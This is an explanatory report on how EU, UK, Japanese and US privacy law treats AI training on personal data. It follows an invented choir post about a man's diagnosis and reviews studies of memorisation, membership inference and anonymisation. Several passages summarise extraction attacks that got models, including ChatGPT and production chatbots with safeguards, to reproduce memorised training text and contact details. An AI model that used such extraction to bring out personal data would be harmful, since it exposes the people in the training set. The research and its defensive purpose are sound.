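On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation, and four of its proposed changes matter for training. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft that member states' governments discussed in February, sets out the Commission's wording with their edits.

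The best-known change is a new Article 88c. It would let a controller rely on legitimate interests, "where appropriate", to process personal data it needs to develop or operate an AI system or model. This would not apply where another law explicitly requires consent or where the data subject's interests override the controller's. The clause refers back to Article 6(1)(f) and keeps the balancing test, although Taylor Wessing (2025) called it a new lawful basis.

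Under Article 88c's safeguards, developers would have to minimise data when choosing sources, be more transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object. They would also have to "protect against non-disclosure" of data that remain in the model, though the Commission must have meant "disclosure".

The second change is an exception to the Article 9 ban on sensitive data. It would cover data that end up in a training set or a model although the developer does not need them. The developer must try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer must keep the data out of the output and away from third parties. A company that releases its model for download would struggle to meet this last duty.

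The third is a definition of scientific research. The work would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest. The EDPB's six factors include all of this, plus verifiability and independence, which the Commission left out, so a company that keeps its training data secret would find the Commission's version much easier to meet. The Commission also wrote in the preamble that research "pursues a legitimate interest", which would settle the first step of the test for anyone who met the definition.

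Finally, the Commission would widen the exception from notice to cover data that a controller collected directly from people. A controller that reused such data for scientific research could publish a general notice if notifying each person was impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The Danish student-aid agency could not have used this exception for its 3,000 applicants, because it was building an administrative tool and had their contact details. A social network doing research on its users' posts would more easily meet the research condition, but it also has their email addresses and so could notify them individually.

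### How the Council removed the AI clause and restored it

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They objected most strongly to a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. They considered a special clause on AI unnecessary because the EDPB had accepted in 2024 that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. They were more open to a common definition of research and to an exception for residual sensitive data, but wanted tighter wording.

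Ten days later, the Council's draft dropped the new definition of personal data and the definition of research. It moved the criteria for research into the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. Under the new preamble, whether work counts as research must depend on its objective characteristics and not only on what the controller declares. The draft also weakened the sentence about research pursuing a legitimate interest, to state that research may be necessary for one.

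In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights groups, welcomed these deletions but warned that other changes could still weaken how authorities apply existing safeguards. The draft still contained Article 88c. In written comments in March, Latvia objected that special rules for AI undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a controller uses (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026).

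The next draft, dated 15 April, deleted Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as a final decision, which it turned out not to be. The headline was also wrong about the law, because deleting the clause would have left Article 6(1)(f) available to developers as before.

By early October, a draft from the Irish presidency of the Council had restored the clause. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that governments were divided. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia repeated the objection about neutrality. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted further changes to the GDPR, and Germany went furthest, proposing to exempt some companies, non-profits and individuals from the regulation entirely.

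EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German government complained about weak protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment for the cookie rules, so its vote was hardly a vote for stricter privacy rules. This may explain why noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause.

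The European Parliament has not settled its position. In October its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, and Aura Salla, a conservative, were working through more than 1,500 amendments. They disagree on the basic aim, as Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection and Salla wants real deregulation. Parliament expects to decide in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating with the Council. The October text is therefore a bargaining position, and developers in December 2026 remain under the existing rules.

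### What the clause would change

With or without Article 88c, a developer would have to show a lawful interest, a need for the data and a favourable balance of interests. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says the article "clarifies, but it does not transform". *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary from June, also finds little practical gain, because the outcome would still depend on the data, the purpose and the risks in each case.

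The clause would rule out the argument that training AI can never be a legitimate interest. Since the EDPB, the CNIL and the Cologne court have already rejected that argument, the clause would probably matter more for how judges weigh the interests on each side. The Cologne court inferred from the AI Act that legislators must have considered large-scale training lawful, and judges could draw a much stronger inference from a clause in the GDPR itself. A judge weighing a chatbot against the privacy of someone like Tomas Berg, the man in the invented choir post, might treat the clause as a sign that Parliament and the Council favour the chatbot.

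Deleting the Commission's version would also have removed its unconditional right to object, an opt-out that the EDPB currently recommends only as an extra safeguard. The Council's October text, now numbered Article 88bis, does not appear to restore that right. According to noyb, it refers to the existing right in Article 21, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the controller can refuse on compelling grounds. If the Council prevails, developers will get the clause without its best safeguard for the people in the training data.

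Cornelißen notes that the Council would apply the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, whereas Article 21 currently covers only processing based on legitimate interest or public-interest tasks. The change could help people whose data a company processes under a contract. It would add little for people whose data is scraped from web pages, because developers who scrape nearly always rely on legitimate interest, which Article 21 already covers.

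noyb goes further and argues that the October text would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, with the company's interest presumed to prevail. Cornelißen reads it differently, as keeping the balancing test because the test is part of Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, since a clause that relies on that article brings its conditions with it. But noyb has a point about breadth. The clause covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development, so a company could cite it for almost any product with an AI component.

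The exception for sensitive data would change the law more than the AI clause would. At present, a developer whose crawl picks up someone's diagnosis relies on the EDPB's comparison with search engines, which no court has tested in full proceedings. With an express exception, developers would no longer have to argue that training resembles indexing. The Council's version covers only incidental, residual data and keeps the duty to delete any that the developer finds.

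The preamble in the February draft also took account of each controller's ability to find and remove sensitive data, so a small company could do less than a large one, even though its model might reveal the same facts about someone's illness.

The Council has also added an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. A developer that bought text with the names replaced might argue that the GDPR did not apply to its training. The argument should fail for Berg's post as long as the original page is online, because anyone could find it by searching for a sentence from the copy. It could succeed for text that was never public, such as customer emails. The EDPB would have to explain what counts as adequate pseudonymisation.

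### The arguments of industry and its critics

Supporters of reform, including Salla in Parliament, argue that Europe cannot build competitive AI companies under the present rules. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who announced the Council's position, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). When the Council cut back the Commission's proposals, Sweden's main business confederation called it a step in completely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

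Developers have reason to complain about uncertainty, as the cases of Meta, X and OpenAI show. But a clause that keeps the case-by-case test would have resolved none of them. Some critics on the industry side see this. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected in June that the Council had moved much of the reform into the preamble and EDPB guidance, while expanding the EDPB's mandate. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer quoted by White, thinks the Commission's AI proposals "create more issues than they simplify".

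To give developers certainty, legislators would have to specify which safeguards make training lawful, such as a filter for named private individuals and an opt-out before training starts. None of the EU drafts specifies them in enough detail for a developer to know in advance whether it complies.

Campaigners object to the direction of the reform. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* attributes the Council's early retreat to pressure from civil society, academics and regulators, but says that what remained still carries dangerous risks. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game".

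That overstates the text, which still requires necessity and a balance, and Ireland's regulator has just declared training on private messages unlawful. noyb's economic argument is stronger. Most European companies have neither the data nor the money to compete with American platforms. Small ones can scrape the open web but cannot train on Facebook's old posts, so permission to reuse old data most benefits the companies that have been collecting it for twenty years.

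### The UK's definition of research

The UK Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The UK GDPR now defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. The definition includes technological development. The House of Lords voted to require that the research also be in the public interest, but the House of Commons removed that requirement.

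A company can meet this definition without publishing anything or submitting to outside ethical review. It could probably claim research status for experiments with a new training method even if it kept the results secret. Claiming that status for a product's final training run would be harder, because a court could decide that nobody would reasonably call the run scientific. Judges have to decide what "reasonably" covers, and they have few cases to guide them.

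Qualifying as research still does not provide a legal basis. The UK's regulator, the ICO, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only available basis for training generative models on scraped data. The Act introduces a list of "recognised legitimate interests", for which a controller can skip the balancing test, but the list covers purposes such as national security, emergencies and preventing crime, and does not include AI training.

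Although the Commons removed the public-interest requirement from the definition, the *Data Protection Act 2018* still normally requires a researcher who uses sensitive data, such as Berg's diagnosis, without explicit consent to show that the research is in the public interest. The research rules also don't cover processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and a chatbot that told Berg's employer about his illness could well do so. A commercial developer could instead rely on the search-engine judgment, which dates from before the end of the Brexit transition and still carries weight in UK courts.

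Like the Commission's proposal, the Act extends the exception from individual notice to data that the controller collected directly from people. The controller must reuse the data only for research, publish a general notice, and show that notifying people individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends partly on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. A platform with fifty million users therefore has a better argument than one with five thousand, although both could notify users by email. The research-only condition limits the harm, because a platform that put the same posts into a product could not use the exception.

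### Japan's exception for statistics and AI

Under Japan's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information*, companies can collect ordinary personal information without consent, but they have to specify their purpose and make it known. They generally need consent to collect sensitive information, such as medical history, or to pass personal data to another organisation. The rule on collecting sensitive information has exceptions, such as when the person, a public body or a news organisation has already published it. In June 2023 Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent.

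Japan's privacy regulator published a plan for reform in January 2026, and the cabinet approved a bill in April. The plan would let companies collect publicly available sensitive information, and pass personal data to each other, without consent if they use the data only to produce statistics, which would include AI development that can be classed as producing statistics. When one organisation passes data to another, both would have to publish their names and what they intend to do, and agree in writing that the data are for statistics only. The recipient could not use the data for anything else or pass them on.

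The reason for the statistics exception is that statistics describe groups, so producing them does little harm to any individual. This reasoning fits a model that estimates how many patients will need a hospital bed, but it fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot can also answer questions about a named person. A developer might reply that training only extracts patterns from billions of sentences, and that harmful answers should be handled by the rules on using the model. How much the exception matters for language models depends on which view the regulator takes in its detailed rules.

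It is unclear whether the Diet, Japan's parliament, had passed the bill by early December 2026. Most of the rules in the June 2020 reform did not apply until April 2022. A similar delay would keep the consent rule in force for some time even if the Diet has already passed the bill.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so companies may use personal information unless a particular rule prevents them. The federal health privacy rules bind doctors, insurers and their contractors, but not other organisations that post health information online or companies that copy it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. It is much harder for the commission to act against a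 developer that has made no promises to the people whose information it copies from web pages.

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and these typically exclude publicly available information from the definition of personal data. California's exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information published by someone the person disclosed it to, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. A developer could therefore treat the choir post as public, unless Berg had asked the members to keep his diagnosis to themselves. Under European law, the result would be nearly the opposite, because Berg did not publish the diagnosis himself.

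The exclusion also limits other Californian laws. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data that states, among other things, whether the data include personal information. The law uses the privacy act's definition of personal information, including the exclusion, so a developer whose data come entirely from public pages could state that it used no personal information.

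Washington State is an exception for health data. Its *My Health My Data Act* (2023) requires consent to collect health information beyond what a service needs, and treats information as public only if the business reasonably believes the consumer made it public. A post about someone's health by another member of their choir would probably not qualify. People can sue developers for violations under the state's consumer protection law.

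University researchers in the United States face federal ethics rules, known as the Common Rule. These apply mainly to research that the government funds or conducts, so they generally don't cover companies that use their own money. The rules protect living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A post that anyone can read is usually not private in this sense, and even when identifiable private information is involved, the rules exempt secondary research if the information is publicly available. A research group could therefore train a model on a web crawl without a full ethics review, whereas the EDPB would expect ethical standards and safeguards from a comparable European project.

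### The choir post under each law

The table covers the case where a company trains a commercial chatbot on the post about Berg's multiple sclerosis and Berg lives in the jurisdiction concerned.

| Law | Does the company need his consent? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| EU, existing rules | Not if it passes the balancing test and the search-engine argument covers his diagnosis | Filtering and other safeguards |
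| EU, Council's October text | Not if it passes the balancing test and his diagnosis is residual | Whether the company tried to avoid and delete such data |
| UK | Not if it passes the balancing test and has an exception for health data | The search-engine argument, or research in the public interest |
| Japan, existing rules | Yes | The choir is not among the publishers whose posts are exempt |
| Japan, under the reform | Not if training counts as producing statistics | The regulator's detailed rules |
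| Most US states | No | The post counts as public |
| Washington State | Probably | Berg did not publish it himself |

Japan's existing law and Washington's health law protect Berg most clearly, because both depend on who published the diagnosis. A developer can apply that rule without a balancing test, but it would first have to find the diagnosis among billions of pages, and a company that never looked could break the rule without anyone noticing. The European rules are less clear about the outcome, but they require the developer to show what it did to find and remove such data. The Japanese reform would remove the consent rule's protection for Berg without adding a European-style balancing test.

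## Whether a trained model still contains personal text

People's rights over a trained model depend on whether it still contains information about them. If a model has retained the invented choir post about Tomas Berg's multiple sclerosis, the company that runs it is processing his health data. He can ask to see that data, object to its use and request its erasure from both the model and the training text. Any other company that runs a copy of the model has duties towards him too. If the model is anonymous, he has rights only over the dataset, and he would have nothing left to request once the developer had deleted the post from its stored crawl.

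Developers gain a lot if a model counts as anonymous, and that finding can even let them keep using a model they trained unlawfully. Researchers can test how much personal text a model retains, but regulators and courts have to decide how much makes the model itself personal data, and they have disagreed.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct all or part of it by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text in its output. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) treat the extraction of a long, distinctive passage as proof of memorisation, and quote an earlier paper's reason: "There is nowhere else it could be." A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised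 the text, because a better method might succeed later.

Short outputs are harder to interpret. A model that completes "anna.lindqvist@" with the name of Anna Lindqvist's employer may have memorised her address or guessed it from the rest of the page.

Membership inference means telling whether a particular text was in the training data. It usually works by checking whether the model predicts the text better than it predicts similar texts from outside the training set. It can succeed without recovering any of the text.

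*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only ordinary access to its output. Two years later Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to reproduce training text word for word, although OpenAI had trained it to avoid this. Both experiments proved that models can leak what they were trained on, but did not settle how often they leak an ordinary person's details.

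### How much a model can hold

A model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. These contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. They gave each model more and more sequences until the total it stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the limit only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

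The figure varies between model families. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from the same kind of test on another family.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They give the size of the training text as around 7 terabytes, which looks too low, since 15 trillion tokens of roughly four characters each come to 60 terabytes. The table uses 60 terabytes and adds a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters.

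| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Training text per byte of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | about 17,000 bytes |
| 8 billion | 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 75,000 bytes |
| 1 trillion | 3.6 | 450 GB | about 130 bytes |

The first model's capacity averages one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly one bit per page, so it cannot be storing most of its training text word for word. Even if compression fit ten bytes of text into every byte of capacity, the model would have room for only 0.06% of what it had processed.

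The last row is less reassuring but also less certain, because the models in the capacity test had at most 20 million parameters, and applying the result to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation. If the same limit holds, a developer that makes its models larger without adding proportionally more text leaves more capacity to store each passage.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on very little data memorised it completely. As the data outgrew the models' capacity, the models stored less about each passage and learned more general patterns. With enough data, they completed passages from the training set about as often as passages they had not been trained on.

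### Why the average misleads

The calculation rules out a model that stores all its training text, but it leaves plenty of room for personal details because they are short. The choir post is about 100 characters long, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold 36 million posts of that length. Subramani and colleagues expect the Pile collection to contain 12.6 million email addresses, which would fill less than a tenth of that space at 25 characters each. A model does not use all its capacity for email addresses, but limited capacity alone would not prevent it from retaining them.

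Models also memorise some passages more than others. Earlier studies traced much of what models memorise to passages that appear many times in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that unusual passages also stand out, even without duplicates. They trained a model with 20 million parameters on mostly English text, and the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. Of the twenty most memorised, seventeen contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one whole Japanese passage from its first token alone.

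Cooper and colleagues show how uneven memorisation can be in a full-sized model. They tested 14 models with published parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A passage counted as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict standard, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

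Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers got it to reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from the opening words of the first chapter. An average over all 200 books would have hidden this. The researchers do not claim to fully understand why a model memorises some texts and not others.

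Commercial chatbots with safeguards can also reproduce long passages, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models*.

A famous novel is quoted all over the web, while Berg's diagnosis may appear on one page, so the people most at risk are probably those whose details appear many times, such as someone named in a court report that hundreds of news sites copied. People with very rare names, or who write in languages that make up little of the training data, may also be more exposed, although the evidence for that is weak because it comes from a model with 20 million parameters.

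### Tests on email addresses and phone numbers

Two studies from 2026 measure personal details directly and reach very different results.

Subramani and colleagues took 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. They gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and counted how often the models continued with the exact detail. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, did so for 13.6% of them. The rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 3% for ordinary phone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% overall. Training the largest model for twice as long made little difference.

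Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that tests of this kind mistake guessing for memorisation. They examined models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. The largest model exactly recovered only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. They then measured how much of each detail had already appeared in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90% for email addresses the model got right and 50% for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When they counted only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language.

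They also gave the models a person's name instead of the original passage and asked for the contact details. The largest model produced the right email address in 0.06% of attempts and the right phone number in fewer than 0.01%.

Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints in the prompt, so some of the 20% they report for email addresses is probably guesswork. Guesswork is a poorer explanation for the IP addresses, because nobody can work out an IP address from a name, though an address may have appeared earlier on the same page. The training data also differed. The Pile includes the Enron emails, which repeat the same addresses many times, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text. The models had probably memorised some details that appeared often and very few that appeared once.

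This partly supports the Cologne court, which let Meta train on users' posts in part because a detail that appears only once would probably not resurface. But both studies used older models, because those have public training data. They also looked for strings in a fixed format, not for sentences like the one about Berg's illness. Tests for exact wording can miss such a sentence. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes a 2022 experiment in which models still leaked memorised information in slightly altered form after a defence had blocked every exact copy.

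The risk is higher when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models can memorise personal details that appeared only in their training inputs, not in the outputs they were trained to produce. The amount memorised varied clearly between the seven languages tested. Fine-tuning consistently increased the number of details that the researchers could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but not from models with 8 to 12 billion, which leaked more before fine-tuning.

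### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference has performed poorly on large language models, but until recently nobody knew whether the models were resistant or the methods were weak. The strongest methods need many comparison models, some trained with a given text and some without it, which takes a great deal of computation. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 such models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts.

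The method's score is the probability that it ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. Under normal training conditions, the method beat guessing but never reached 0.7. It scored higher when a model had processed the same text several times, reaching about 0.8 after ten passes through the data. Texts that the model processed late in training were easier to detect, and long texts often were too.

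Of the 1,000 texts the method was most confident about, 713 had been in the training set of the model under attack, when guessing would have got about 500 right. When the researchers tried to extract those 713 texts from the model, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens right. So a text can leave a detectable trace in a model even when nobody could realistically extract it. But a short fact takes up far fewer than 50 tokens, so the experiment does not prove that such facts are equally hard to extract.

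Knowing that someone's data were used in training reveals little if the model was trained on the open web. A neighbour who learns that the choir post was in the crawl learns nothing about the person beyond what is in the post. It reveals much more if the training data come from a single sensitive source, because proof that a clinic's model was trained on Berg's record would also prove that he was a patient there.

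### Hamburg's answer and the EDPB's

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the position most favourable to developers. His office's July 2024 discussion paper concluded that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numbers that describe how tokens relate to each other, and in the commissioner's view these numbers do not refer to any identifiable person. So, he reasoned, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand the erasure of anything inside it. People can still exercise their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it answers, and the training itself must still comply with the GDPR.

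This fits most of what a model processes, as the capacity calculation shows, but not the passages it has memorised. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, yet zipping a patient's record doesn't make it anonymous. If the right prompt reliably brings out a person's details, it hardly matters that the parameters look like meaningless numbers.

The EDPB rejected the general claim in Opinion 28/2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. In its view, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. Models trained on personal data are therefore not always anonymous, and regulators have to examine each one. A model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for any data subject:

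- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model available only to a company's employees may therefore need less testing than one open to the public. The developer has to document its case. The EDPB mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, calculated in the table, as possible evidence. Passing a test against known attacks proves only that the model resists those attacks. If a regulator cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

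The EDPB considers that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data from the training set, for example by imitating a person's voice or answering questions about specific people. The EDPB does not apply this to general-purpose chatbots, but they come close to fitting the description, because developers expect them to be able to say who runs a country or who won an Olympic medal. If the description did cover them, hardly any large chatbot would be anonymous.

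This would give Berg only limited help, because a model can contain personal data about a prime minister and none about Berg. The GDPR would apply to the company that runs the model, but Berg's right to erasure covers only data concerning him, so somebody would still have to find out whether the model had retained his diagnosis.

### EDPS v SRB

A September 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on pseudonymised comments also matters for AI models. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without first telling the people who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told them.

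The Court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key but anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about the recipient, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and the data were personal for the SRB at that point.

The judgment gives companies that merely use a model a decent argument that it is anonymous for them. A bank whose staff use a model through a filtered service may have no realistic way to extract Berg's diagnosis, so the model could be anonymous for the bank but personal data for the developer. The argument is weaker if the model outputs Berg's full name along with his illness, because the bank can then identify him without a key.

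It also works badly for models that anyone can download. The Court held that data are personal for a transfer, and for the recipient, if it cannot be ruled out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people in them. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), they also become personal for the organisation that passes them on. A developer that publishes its model cannot know who will download it or what they could extract. A licence that forbids extraction would not be enough, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

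### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB adopted those guidelines as a draft in July 2026. They take account of the SRB judgment and replace advice from 2014, according to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October, the date given in Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

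The draft sets out three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis:

- no record isolates one individual through a unique combination of details;
- nobody can link the data to other information about the same individual;
- nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from the data.

A language model has no separate records, so the criterion on inference matters most. The EDPB expressly applies it to models prompted for new information about a person. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable individual. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests and it relies on the data under examination, not on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone could infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement is still not personal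 data about Connor.

Luo and colleagues draw the same distinction between guessing and memorising. A model passes if it uses general knowledge to work out an employee's email address from the employee's name and the company's usual format, but fails if it can give the address only because the address was in its training data.

When nobody can trace how a model reached an inference about a person, the EDPB suggests testing whether the inference relied on that person's data or on general knowledge. The developer compares the model's answer with that of a second version trained without the person's data. If only the first version supports the inference, the inference relies on that data. This is a sound test, and Hayes and colleagues ran something close to it, but they needed thousands of small models. No developer will retrain a full-sized model for each person who complains. A developer that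 cannot make the comparison, for instance because it has deleted the original data, can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough.

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the protection works for every person in it, and a re-identification technique can succeed by identifying just one. Average figures are therefore nearly useless to a developer. Luo and colleagues' low recovery rates would not establish anonymity if a few hundred people's details could be recovered reliably.

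The draft also gives a less strict example, in which someone uses data on a large organisation's staff to infer salaries, gets one right and is confident of that, but cannot tell which one it is. The EDPB does not count this as a successful identification, because the result gives no reliable information about anyone. A model that invents ten phone numbers for Berg, one of them correct, might be treated the same way. But the user could call all ten, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider that AI agents make it easier to gather and combine information. It also warns that identification generally becomes easier over time, so a model that was anonymous when released may not stay anonymous.

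### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect what they have learned from all their training texts and do not store particular ones. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself a copy under copyright law, in addition to the copies in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court considered them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

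The court did not apply the GDPR. Copyright protects original expression, so it does not cover the fact that Berg has multiple sclerosis, but data protection law covers that fact in any wording. The evidence that convinced the Munich court would also be harder to find in a privacy case, because a model could not reproduce a complete song lyric by chance but might link a common illness to a common name that way.

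The ruling still weakens the Hamburg commissioner's reasoning. He relied on the nature of tokens and parameters, which is the same whether the training text is lyrics or diagnoses. If a model can contain a copy of a song, its mathematical form is no reason to assume it cannot contain a sentence about a person.

### Harm that does not depend on memorisation

A model can also harm people even if it has retained nothing about them. A chatbot asked about Berg may make up a conviction or a bankruptcy because such details often appear in texts about people with similar names or jobs. The answer is personal data about him even though it is false. The Hamburg commissioner and the EDPB agree that Berg can demand a correction from the company that runs the chatbot.

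The EDPB's 2024 Opinion and 2026 draft guidelines differ on whether such an answer also affects the status of the model. The Opinion counts inaccurate data that a model produces by statistical inference among the personal data someone might obtain from it. The draft points the other way, since an invented conviction does not rely on anything the training data contained about Berg. The EDPB should reconcile the two in the final guidelines. Under the draft, a model could be anonymous and still produce false personal data. Its operator would be responsible for each answer, but the rules on erasure would not require anyone to change the model.

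A model's accurate guesses about people raise a similar problem. The Opinion cites work by Staab and colleagues, who showed that language models can infer details such as where people live from what they write online. The model doesn't need to have been trained on those people's posts, because the user supplies them in the prompt. Removing every name from the training data would not prevent this, since the model relies on general knowledge of how people write and live.

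Finally, many chatbots can search the web. If the choir's forum is still online, a chatbot can find the post about Berg and repeat it to his employer, even if no trace of it remains in the model. Persuading the choir to delete the page would protect him from this better than retraining the model without the post.

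## Which safeguards protect the people in the data

The choir in the invented example could delete the post about Tomas Berg's multiple sclerosis, but that would protect him only from crawlers that had not yet copied it. Once a crawler has copied the post, he depends mostly on safeguards that developers run themselves. Regulators in Europe and Canada have relied on these safeguards when accepting training without consent, so it matters what each one prevents, how well it performs in tests, whether it covers people like Berg who did not write the text about them, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

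### Leaving websites out of the crawl

Developers can exclude whole websites from scraping, which leaves them nothing from those sites to mask or delete later. This doesn't require software that can recognise a name or a diagnosis, but excluding sites misses private details on ordinary ones such as a choir's. If developers published lists of the sites they had scraped, as the EDPB suggests, anyone could check which sites they had excluded.

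Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay off their pages, but this works only if the crawlers obey it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested AI crawlers on websites they had set up themselves. Seven of the eight crawlers they could test obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, while ByteDance's did not. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) gives indirect evidence that Common Crawl complies. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's recent crawls blocked its crawler, compared with 0.35% of the sites it had recorded.

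More recent figures look much worse. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%. TollBit sells services for monitoring and charging bots, so it benefits from the impression that robots.txt does not work. Its totals also cover all AI bots, including those that open a page to answer a chatbot user's question.

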